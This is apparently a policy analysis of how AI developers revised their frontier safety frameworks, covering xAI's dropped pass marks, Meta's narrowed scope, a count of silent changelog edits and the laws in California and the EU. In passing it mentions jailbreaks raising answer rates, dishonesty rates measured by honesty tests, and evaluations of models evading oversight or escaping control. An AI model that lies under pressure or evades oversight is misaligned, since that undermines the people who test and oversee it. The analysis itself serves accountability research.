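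But xAI could turn the failure into a pass without changing the model. If it added 100 blatant requests that Grok always refuses, the model would answer 12 of 300, which is also 4%. The result also depends on how testers ask the questions. A model that answers 8 when they ask plainly might answer 60 when they use a jailbreak, and xAI did not specify which score counts. Even if a model passes, an attacker who keeps trying may be more likely to succeed than fail. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, someone who tries 20 wordings of a question has a 56% chance of getting an answer.

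The mark also measures how often a model answers, not how good the answers are. If one Grok model gives vague answers to 4% of the questions and its successor gives expert answers to 4%, both pass, although the second is more dangerous. A developer can therefore keep the same mark for years while accepting more risk. The marks in the February drafts had less of this problem because they limited what Grok could get right.

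The honesty threshold lasted longest, since the 50% figure xAI gave as an example in February became the rule in August. It is also lenient, because a model that lies under pressure 49 times in 100 meets it. xAI did not explain why it chose 50%. The company set no threshold for hacking because outside assessments had found its models less capable than a human professional. Instead, it relied on training Grok to refuse clearly criminal requests.

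### Outside testing and the release record

In February 2025 xAI wrote that both internal and qualified external red teams "will" test Grok's safeguards by looking for ways around them. In August it wrote only that it continually evaluated and improved Grok's resistance to attacks, without saying who would do the evaluating. Zhu classes this as a weakening because outsiders no longer had a guaranteed role.

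xAI still mentioned outsiders in other roles. Experts from several organisations had helped it choose which weapons topics to filter, and outside testers had assessed its models' hacking ability. It also said it "may" give external red teams unredacted copies of what it publishes. None of this commits xAI to letting outsiders attack the safeguards. The loss matters for the 1-in-20 mark in particular, because a low score means little if nobody has tried hard to raise it.

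xAI set its two numerical criteria about six weeks after Grok 4 became public, so neither was a published condition of that release. For later models, the framework listed test results among the things xAI "may publish", and xAI planned to share them with "relevant audiences" at each major release. xAI has issued model cards for Grok models, but it could omit a score without breaking its own rule. Outsiders can run MASK themselves, but the restricted questions are internal, so for those they would have to rely on the score xAI reports.

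The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) of 30 December, kept both numerical criteria and tightened some of the surrounding text. xAI had focused on events that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It now used the definition in a new California law, which starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured. It also promised to review risks such as evading oversight before using a model widely inside the company. But it repeated word for word its August statements that its models were worse at hacking than professionals and showed no high levels of worrying tendencies, although it had released Grok 4.1 since then. Readers can't tell whether xAI had repeated the assessments.

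### The numbers disappear

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force from 30 June, has no pass marks and names no tests. xAI now applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security and refers to risk tiers that it does not describe. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

The new text is stricter in several ways. It requires xAI to evaluate a model before public release and to carry out a full assessment at least once a year. It also adds manipulation to the risks covered and drops the passage that let benefits outweigh a bad test result. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the standard for release went up or down, because the company may still use the old numerical criteria, or better ones, without publishing them.

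In December xAI described its models as weaker hackers than professionals, but by June it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift" in developing and carrying out cyberattacks. This was a good reason to add a numerical criterion for hacking, which xAI lacked, but it instead removed the two numerical criteria it had. Much of its new vocabulary comes from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, yet under that code, as METR quotes it, risk tiers should be "measurable". In July the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh in its safety index, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

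### Meta's first framework and an unannounced edit

Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. For each outcome, it describes threat scenarios (ways the outcome could happen) and then tests whether a model has the abilities those scenarios require.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* of February 2025 covered its forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the most advanced models. A model was at the Critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta would stop developing the model if the company could not reduce the danger. A model was at the High level if it gave significant help towards a catastrophe, and Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate.

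Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objects that "uniquely" is unclear, because a model might not count if a rival's model or a small group of experts could do the same thing. It also points out that a model needed every ability a scenario required, so one that solved a single important step would stay below the threshold. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the rules to mean mainly that Meta would keep a dangerous model's weights private and might still offer the model through its own servers. That would have been a real restriction for a company known for letting anyone download its models.

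By 28 March 2025 Meta had edited the document without changing its version number. Zhu found that Meta had deleted the words "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that equalled the best available. About a week later Meta released its Llama 4 models with downloadable weights. The narrower wording made it easier to treat a strong model as outside the framework, though the timing does not show that Meta made the edit for Llama 4. In the same edit, Meta tied the rule against release to threat scenarios instead of catastrophic outcomes. This may have made the rule stricter, since a scenario is one step short of the outcome.

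### A lower threshold and a milder consequence

Meta released version 2 of the same policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 7 April 2026 with a change log. Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as its main standard, and defined a substantial contribution as "a material factor" in the outcome. A model that supplies a missing step in making a chemical weapon can now reach High even if a rival's model could supply the same step, whereas under version 1.1 Meta could argue that its model did not uniquely enable anything.

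Meta also changed how it responds to High and Critical risk. The label for High went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the one for Critical from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The change is smaller than the new labels suggest, because the old rules already let Meta go ahead once it had reduced the risk, and the new ones still require safeguards that bring it down to moderate or lower. In practice, Meta mainly changed the default from stopping to proceeding on conditions. Oddly, it limits its security measures for Critical models to what is "commercially practicable" but sets no such limit for High models.

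The new scope is wider than the old one. It covers a model that is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models, or that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The change log compares this scope with the narrowed wording of March 2025, but lists only one earlier version, dated 3 February. It omits the fact that Meta's original scope had included models that only matched the best ones.

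Meta measures added risk against inconsistent baselines. In its cyberattack scenarios, it compares a model with what is possible without frontier AI, which is a fixed baseline. But it defines uplift studies, its experiments on how much a model helps people, as comparisons with a group that already has "existing AI models", and that baseline changes as new models are released.

### The same model, released in different ways

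Meta's business no longer depends on one kind of release, and version 2 of its framework distinguishes five: use by staff, access for vetted outsiders, trials with a small share of users, release inside Meta's products, and publication of the weights. The rating depends on which kind Meta plans, because people can download and retrain a model whose weights are published.

In the hacking test, for example, Meta starts with simple challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds less than 75% of the time in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. The test is cautious because a model that solves a challenge on only 13% of attempts has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten. If a model scores 60% by itself, 70% with extra tools, and 80% after further training on hacking, it passes for use in Meta's apps, where users can't retrain it. To release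 the weights, Meta must use the 80% score, so it must provisionally rate the model High and hold the release until it has run more realistic tests.

Other figures in version 2 are looser. In Meta's example for a model above the moderate level, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test of requests about biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks, so up to 60% of answers to an attacker could be unsafe. Meta treats these figures as minimums and also requires strong evidence that the safeguards work. The figures include a score under attack, which xAI's 1-in-20 mark does not, but they offer little reassurance about a model with downloadable weights, because further training can remove refusals.

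Meta also uses MASK, with an example threshold of "at least 40%". If that figure is the share of cases in which the model does not lie, a model that lied 55% of the time would meet Meta's threshold but fail xAI's 2025 rule. Neither company explained why it chose its threshold.

Version 2 of Meta's framework has much firmer rules on publication than xAI's. Meta "will publish" a report with each frontier release, including test results, how hard testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and the reasons for the decision. Meta must also assess a more capable model before trying it on a small group of users, so it couldn't postpone the assessment by calling the model experimental. The Chief AI Officer approves releases.

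### How Meta judged Muse Spark

The first model Meta announced under version 2 was Muse Spark, a reasoning model. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) reports that the company tested the model with and without safeguards and found "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured". The company also concluded that the model lacked the autonomy to pose a risk of escaping human control. The announcement gives no scores or risk levels and refers readers to a separate Safety & Preparedness Report.

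The conclusion about autonomy could rest on either of two tests, one much harder than the other. Meta first checks whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, a level Anthropic's models had passed by then. A model that can do this goes on to harder tests, such as doing the research work of a senior engineer at Meta. A model that failed the first test would have a wide margin of safety, but one that passed it and failed a harder test would have much less.

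Meta published the announcement on 8 April, one day after the date on the new framework, so it had tested Muse Spark before the public could read the criteria. Meta may well have settled the criteria internally long before, but outsiders can't rule out that it adjusted them after seeing the results. The next model will be a better test of the criteria because they are now public.

### Which lasted longer

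Meta argues that outcomes are "more stable and enduring" than the abilities of any particular model, and its record supports this. METR quotes the three chemical and biological outcomes from version 1.1, and version 2 keeps all three with only small edits, such as adding chemical weapons to the second. The threat scenarios under these outcomes changed more. Meta changed a scenario about small groups carrying out complex laboratory procedures into one about making crude attacks more harmful, and did not list this in the change log. Another scenario probably still covers the laboratory work.

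xAI's two marks survived one revision and vanished at the next. On this evidence, broad outcomes are easier to keep constant, but this is partly because they decide so little. A company can go on opposing the spread of biological weapons whatever its models can do. The parts of Meta's framework that determine whether a particular model may be released are its scope, the meaning of its thresholds and the required response, and Meta rewrote all of them within 14 months. It also says that it has no fixed set of tests and may revise its example figures.

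Meta shows how a broad threshold can include a number. Like Google, it refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but it measures this by whether models reach the top of new benchmarks within six months of the benchmarks' publication. Models would have to do this in several fields, at least twice in each. The measure is imperfect because it depends on how hard people make the benchmarks, but readers will be able to see if Meta changes the six months to three.

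## How often frameworks change and how often developers say so

Meta left part of its revision out of its changelog, and xAI has never published a changelog. To find out how common such omissions are, Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and every changelog, redline or announcement in which they described a revision. Zhu published the results in September 2026 and corrected them in November.

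Seven of the twelve developers have revised their frameworks under a new version label. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia have not. Zhu's list contains 19 revisions: one in 2024, eight in 2025 and ten in the first seven months of 2026. Anthropic made eight of the 19, including five of the ten in 2026. The other developers made six revisions in 2025 and five in the first seven months of 2026, so their pace has also increased, but by less.

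The number of versions is a poor guide to how much a framework has changed. OpenAI's single rewrite altered 42 commitments, while Anthropic's version 3.1 altered five.

### Coding 710 commitments

Zhu compared twelve of the 19 revisions with the versions they replaced, one commitment at a time. The other seven were Anthropic's version 2.1, Google's version 2.0, and the five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline. A commitment is any statement of what the developer does or will do, whether the wording is "must" or only "may". Zhu looked for each old commitment's counterpart in the new version, then looked for commitments that appeared only in the new version.

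This produced 710 entries. Each commitment was unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, added, or moved to another document or a non-binding section. A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Rewording at the same strength and editing a list of examples don't count as material, but shortening a list that begins with "including" does, because that list defines what the rule covers. By this standard, 480 of the entries were material changes.

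Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the developer's own account of the revision, without reading the framework. Three cases show the possible answers:

- **Announced.** Meta's change log states that its response to High risk went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced.** Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions may be less frequent.
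- **Silent.** OpenAI dropped a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this.

### The strict and lenient rates

The partly announced changes could reasonably count either way, so Zhu calculates two silent revision rates:

> strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
>
> lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

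OpenAI announced 18 of its 42 material changes, partly announced 14 and left out 10. The strict rate, the share of changes that a reader of the changelog would not properly understand, is therefore (10 + 14) ÷ 42, or 57%. The lenient rate, the share that the reader would not hear about at all, is 10 ÷ 42, or 24%.

| Revision | Type of account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
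|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
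| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The 95% intervals run from about 59% to 69% for the strict rate and from 26% to 35% for the lenient one. They are probably too narrow because they treat each change as independent, even though one person may have written the whole changelog. xAI's four revisions contain another 88 material changes, which Zhu excludes from both rates because xAI published no account to compare them with. Counting all of them as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

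Developers announced some kinds of framework changes more fully than others. They did not fully announce 46% of changes to which risks they test for, 60% of changes to thresholds and triggers, and 72% of changes to how they test. But each group of changes is small, and Zhu draws no conclusions from the differences between them.

### Most existing commitments became weaker

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%, interval 70% to 80%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The figure depends partly on Zhu counting mixed changes as weakenings. Without the 54 mixed cases, the share is 70%. The share stays between 67% and 78% whichever developer Zhu leaves out.

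Three revisions weakened some of the existing commitments they changed: 6 of 16 in Google's version 3.1, 11 of 24 in Meta's version 2, and 1 of 4 in xAI's December 2025 version.

The 75% figure excludes 174 new commitments, so it does not measure how much the frameworks weakened as a whole. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes. That count would be too generous, since a new sentence about what a developer "may" do adds little. The additions matter most for Meta, whose revision added 57 commitments and changed only 24 existing ones.

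The count also gives every commitment the same weight. Microsoft's less frequent discussions count as one weakening, and so does Anthropic's decision in version 3.0 to drop its rule on pausing training. A developer could weaken ten minor promises and strengthen the one that decides whether a dangerous model gets released, and its total would still look bad.

Developers described weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. Under the strict definition, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings. The same pattern appears in seven of the eight revisions with an account, though several of these contain only two to four strengthenings. The exception is Anthropic's version 2.0, in which 45% of weakenings and 60% of strengthenings were silent. The gap is widest in Google's version 3.1, where Google fully announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings.

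The gap almost disappears under the lenient definition, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings, so developers were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change. When a rule had become weaker, though, they more often named the subject of the change without making its direction clear. Google, for example, said it had "sharpened" its thresholds when it had made one of them vaguer.

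### Changelogs, prose and redlines

Itemised changelogs did slightly better than prose announcements, with strict rates of 61% and 70% respectively, but the difference could easily be chance. Zhu labelled three of the eight revisions as prose and five as itemised in all 56 possible ways, and about one in eight of these arrangements produced a gap at least as large as the real one. On the lenient definition, the rates are 29% and 32%.

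Longer explanations did not clearly help either. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and had a strict rate of 67%, while Google's explanation of version 3.1 had 358 words and a rate of 48%. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower rates, but this relationship nearly disappears after adjusting for the number of changes each account had to cover. A list of changes is useful only if it is complete, and Microsoft fully announced 3 of 21 changes in its six-item list.

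A redline shows every edit, so Zhu assigns redlined revisions a rate of zero and excludes them from the totals. As a check, Zhu traced one of them, Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes among 61 commitments, all of which appeared in the redline. Together, Anthropic's changelog and website note described the substance of three, mentioned a fourth vaguely and omitted the fifth.

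Even with the redline, readers had to work out which edits mattered and whether they made the policy stricter. That is manageable for version 3.1, whose redline has 15 marked passages, six of them purely editorial. It would be much harder for a rewrite like version 3.0, where almost everything would be marked. Anthropic has published redlines mainly for small revisions, so it is unclear from the record how well they work for large ones.

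Developers sometimes also replace a file without changing its version label. Zhu found nine such replacements, and eight were harmless or nearly so. Google corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, for example, and Microsoft repaired broken text. Only Meta's March 2025 replacement materially changed any commitments. Most of these edits needed no announcement, but readers can't know that unless someone kept the old file.

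Developers can also remove old versions of their frameworks. The changelog for Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them. Readers can see how Anthropic describes the changes but can't check the descriptions against the earlier texts.

### Structural secrecy or decoupling

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is structural secrecy, an idea the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In a large organisation, each specialist sees only part of the work, so nobody sees how all the small departures from the rules add up. Similarly, the people who write a safety framework's changelog would list the changes they know about and miss the rest. The omissions would be uneven, but there would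 be no reason to expect weakenings to be left out more often than other changes.

The other explanation is decoupling, in which an organisation separates the formal structure it shows to outsiders from what it does. A company that wants to appear careful would then be quicker to publicise new protections than looser rules. Zhu thinks the results fit decoupling better because weakenings were more often silent under the strict definition.

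The corrected figures support a more mixed conclusion. Developers omitted weakenings and strengthenings from their changelogs at nearly the same rate, as structural secrecy predicts. But they described 37% of weakenings only vaguely, compared with 22% of strengthenings, which is closer to what decoupling predicts. Both could be happening, with changelog writers missing some changes and describing others in flattering terms.

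Neither result shows that developers meant to mislead. Zhu points out that the people who write changelogs may be enthusiastic about the new measures they worked on. Some may also sincerely see a looser rule as a clarification, as OpenAI did with its requirement for safeguards against misalignment.

### How reliable the counts are

A system based on Anthropic's Claude, a language model, produced all 710 coding entries. Zhu reviewed 244 individually and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and changing one. Zhu also designed the coding rules and had a hypothesis about the results, so an independent human coder would have been a valuable check.

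Zhu later ran the coding three more times and re-examined the 249 entries on which at least one run disagreed. This changed the announcement code for 125 of them, mostly from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The share of weakenings fell from 77% to 75%.

One of the re-examined entries shows why the codes are debatable. Anthropic's old policy included a promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances if the company couldn't secure them, and version 3.0 dropped that promise. Anthropic did not mention deletion in its announcement, but it did explain that it was replacing its hardest unilateral commitments with more realistic ones. Zhu first coded the change as partly announced and later as announced. Someone who wanted to know whether the deletion promise had survived might disagree with the later code.

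Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries as a further check. Zhu measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.92 on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker, but only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them is therefore more reliable than the exact share of changes that went unannounced. Another drawback is that every coder was a Claude model, made by one of the companies under study.

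The results also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. Suppose a developer changes six commitments in one section and announces only one of the changes. Five changes are silent if the coder counts commitments, but none are if the coder counts sections, because the developer has announced a revision to that section. When Zhu counts sections this way, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. If a section instead counts as silent when more than half of its changes are silent, the strict rate is 58%.

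Nobody has applied the same method to revised safety standards outside AI, such as those in aviation or medicine, so a strict rate of 64% could be unusually high or fairly normal. Either way, a reader can't rely on a developer's own summary to find out what has changed.

### Scores for whole frameworks

Counting changes doesn't show how good a framework was before or after them. The earlier assessment that Zhu cites on the need for changelogs measures quality more directly. It scored the same twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions.

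Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for version 2.2 of its policy. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard was deliberately demanding, but a developer that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that most frameworks could improve by adopting practices already in use.

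Two developers revised their frameworks while the assessment was under way, and both lost marks on some criteria:

| Revision | Change | Criteria on which the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Dropped its commitment to outside testing of safeguards | Outside checks on safeguards, repetition of tests by outsiders, external auditing |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Replaced firm wording with "may" in several places | Escalation of problems, sharing information with outsiders |
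| Google, 2.0 to 3.0 | Made monitoring after release less specific | Checking that safeguards still work |
| Google, 2.0 to 3.0 | Made thresholds less precise and allowed comparisons with competitors | Definition of thresholds and of acceptable risk |
| Google, 2.0 to 3.0 | Stopped naming the councils that approve decisions | Advice and challenge within the company |

These examples are consistent with Zhu's finding that both revisions mostly weakened existing commitments. They don't establish that either framework became worse overall, because both lists leave out what the developers added. The scores are also limited because they give a developer credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to be useful.

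Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that a panel of seven experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". The panel graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which gives Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The finding is a judgment rather than a count of changes, and several of the experts have long worried about advanced AI. But it agrees with Zhu's findings about the direction of change, using different methods.

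### No equivalent count of tests or decisions

No published study appears to have measured how developers' dangerous-capability tests or release decisions changed across successive models. Zhu deliberately excludes system cards, so the silent revision rate covers only the written rules. A developer can change its practice without changing those rules. Gallagher reports that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% a week after setting a limit of 50%, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to a coding model. xAI kept the limit in its next framework, so comparing the two texts would show no change in the criterion.

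Conversely, Anthropic delayed training and releases in November 2026 even though its written policy had become less demanding. A count of textual changes would not show that delay either.

A few studies come close to measuring what developers do in practice. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compares successive releases from the same developers and finds that the developers came to report less often and in less detail on matters such as bias and environmental impact, which release criteria do not cover. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examines tests for chemical and biological risks, but it compares three reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard and does not follow any developer over time.

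*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders can connect published safety tests to the models that customers use. Six of the nine developers in its sample published safety comparisons between versions, which researchers could use to study how tests change. But none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one the developer had tested. Developers can change a model's filters, instructions or weights after release without changing the name customers see. DeepSeek, for example, has replaced the model behind the name deepseek-chat several times since May 2024.

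Outsiders could try to repeat the tests, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. A proper study of release decisions would need each model's results on the same tests, the developer's reasons for changing any test, and the safeguards in place at release. Developers publish some of this in system cards, enough to compare individual cases but not to calculate an industry-wide rate.

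## Laws on revising and following a safety framework

Developers wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily and could change them freely. They still can, but the largest developers now have legal duties in California and the European Union when they make changes. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how the company sets its capability thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them when deciding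 on a release. The law sets no thresholds itself, so a company can choose very high ones.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act does not define this term, so companies must judge which edits count. Raising a numerical pass mark surely would count, but replacing a test that the framework never named might not.

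By the day it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can use a system card for this. Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the public got access, and a similar delay would now break the law for any model above the computing limit. The duty also covers a "substantially modified" version of an older model, but each developer describes in its own framework how it decides which versions qualify.

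Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same limit applies if it fails to publish a required document or makes a materially false or misleading statement about how well it follows its framework, though the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Employees who work on safety risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. Their reports are useful because outsiders rarely see how a company ran its tests. An earlier draft also required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

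The duty to comply is the most important part of SB 53 because it makes a company's promises binding. It also gives companies a reason to promise less. Under xAI's old limit of 1 in 20, a model that answered 12 of 200 restricted questions would clearly have failed, and releasing it would have been a violation. A prosecutor would find it much harder to prove that xAI had broken its current rule, which relies on an overall judgment of the evidence. This may or may not be why xAI dropped its numbers.

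SB 53 is stricter than some frameworks about risks that competitors' models already pose. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes danger from information that people can already get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can't claim this exception on the grounds that a competitor's model gives the same answers.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

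The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, which it calls systemic. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft among the signatories, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not listed, so it has to show compliance in another way.

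The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further than SB 53 because it requires developers to define acceptable risk and act on that definition. For each of the main risks, a developer must set "measurable" tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must outline the safeguards each tier would require, justify its criteria, and leave a safety margin for errors such as failing to elicit a model's full capabilities. It may develop, release or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

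A developer that follows the Code should therefore have at least a rough outline of the safeguards for its next tier before a model reaches that tier. OpenAI had not published such an outline for Critical models when Astra came close to that level.

For every revision, the developer must write a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and date. It must send the unredacted text to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five business days of confirming it. At least every 12 months after releasing a model, the developer must assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether it has been followed, and record any lapses and the reasons for them. A serious incident can require an earlier assessment. The public may see much less, since developers need only publish a summary of the framework, and only if this is necessary to assess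 or reduce the risks.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company with $20 billion in sales could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists access to models and recalls among the Commission's other powers.

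### New York and the federal government

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the law with California's and take effect on 1 January 2027. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

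New York could still become stricter than California, because its Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules under the Act. A new office in the department will share enforcement with the state's Attorney General, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The federal government has tried to discourage state laws of this kind. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge those that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and New York's governor signed the RAISE amendments three months later. But under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could remove California's duty to follow a framework without replacing it.

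### A threshold changed a week before launch

The imaginary developer in this example is large enough for SB 53 to apply and has signed the European Code. Its rule requires filters if volunteers with the model succeed at least 10 percentage points more often than volunteers without it. Its new model scores 12 points. On Monday 5 October 2026 the developer raises the threshold to 15 points, and on 12 October it releases the model without filters.

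| Date | California | European Code |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September | No duty | Possible deadline for confirming the framework, two weeks before launch |
| 12 October (launch) | Publish a summary of the risk assessments and results | Give the AI Office the new framework and changelog, and a report justifying the release |
| 4 November | Publish the new framework and a justification | No further duty |

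California's law would probably not stop the launch. If the developer had kept its rule, releasing the model without filters would have violated its framework. By changing the rule first, the developer can argue that it complied, and it doesn't have to explain the change until more than three weeks after launch.

That argument carries some legal risk. The only framework on the company's website on launch day might still contain the 10-point mark. The Attorney General could argue that this text binds the company until it publishes another, since the law requires it to comply with the framework it publishes. A statement on launch day that the company had followed its framework could also be misleading. SB 53 doesn't settle when an unpublished change takes effect, so a cautious company would publish the change first.

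One of two possible obstacles in the European Code is that a developer must confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. If this requirement applies to revisions, the developer has to wait until 19 October. But the deadline appears in the measure on creating a framework, and the separate measure on updating one doesn't repeat it, so the developer could argue that it applies only to the first version.

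The other obstacle is that the developer would have to explain why the new criterion, a 15-point mark with a safety margin, keeps the risk acceptable. New laboratory evidence might support that explanation, but the model's score of 12 would not. The AI Office could reject the explanation and restrict or recall the model. However, it doesn't have to approve releases in advance, and it might receive the new framework only on launch day. The developer could also send its full report on the model up to 15 business days late if it supplied an interim version and the AI Office accepted that the developer was acting in good faith.

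### Which document binds?

Anthropic and OpenAI responded to these laws by writing compliance documents separate from their main frameworks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. When announcing the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

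OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its older Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Someone who read only the Preparedness Framework would conclude that OpenAI had stopped treating manipulation as a severe risk to assess before release.

Anthropic has updated its compliance document later than its Responsible Scaling Policy. A changelog that Zhu reproduces shows that Anthropic revised the automated research threshold in the compliance document on 8 June 2026, 67 days after redefining it in the policy. During that interval, it judged Mythos Preview by the policy's new definition. The delay was 13 days for the novel weapons threshold and 16 days for the July change to the research threshold. Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier compliance texts, so it is hard to check how much the definitions differed in the meantime.

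The June revision resembles the imaginary case because Anthropic changed the novel weapons threshold in its compliance document one day before it released Fable 5. But it had published the same change in its main policy two weeks earlier, and it gave Fable 5 much the same safeguards it had planned for models above the threshold. The change therefore made little difference to how well Anthropic protected the model. Still, it shows that a developer can change a legally relevant threshold just before a launch.

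If the two documents conflict, the compliance document is more likely to be legally binding, because the company wrote it to meet the law. But SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, which also describes the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework. A prosecutor could argue that a company must follow every such document it publishes. The company could reply that the law requires only one framework and that it has identified which one.

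Even if a company won that argument, it could still be liable for claiming to follow its Preparedness Framework while breaking it, because SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The simplest solution would be for each company to specify which document prevails. Otherwise, it can promise more in the document people read than in the one it expects a court to apply.

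Commitments can also move between documents. Zhu found that when Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy, it moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance document and did not tell readers in its announcement where they had gone.

### Enforcement so far

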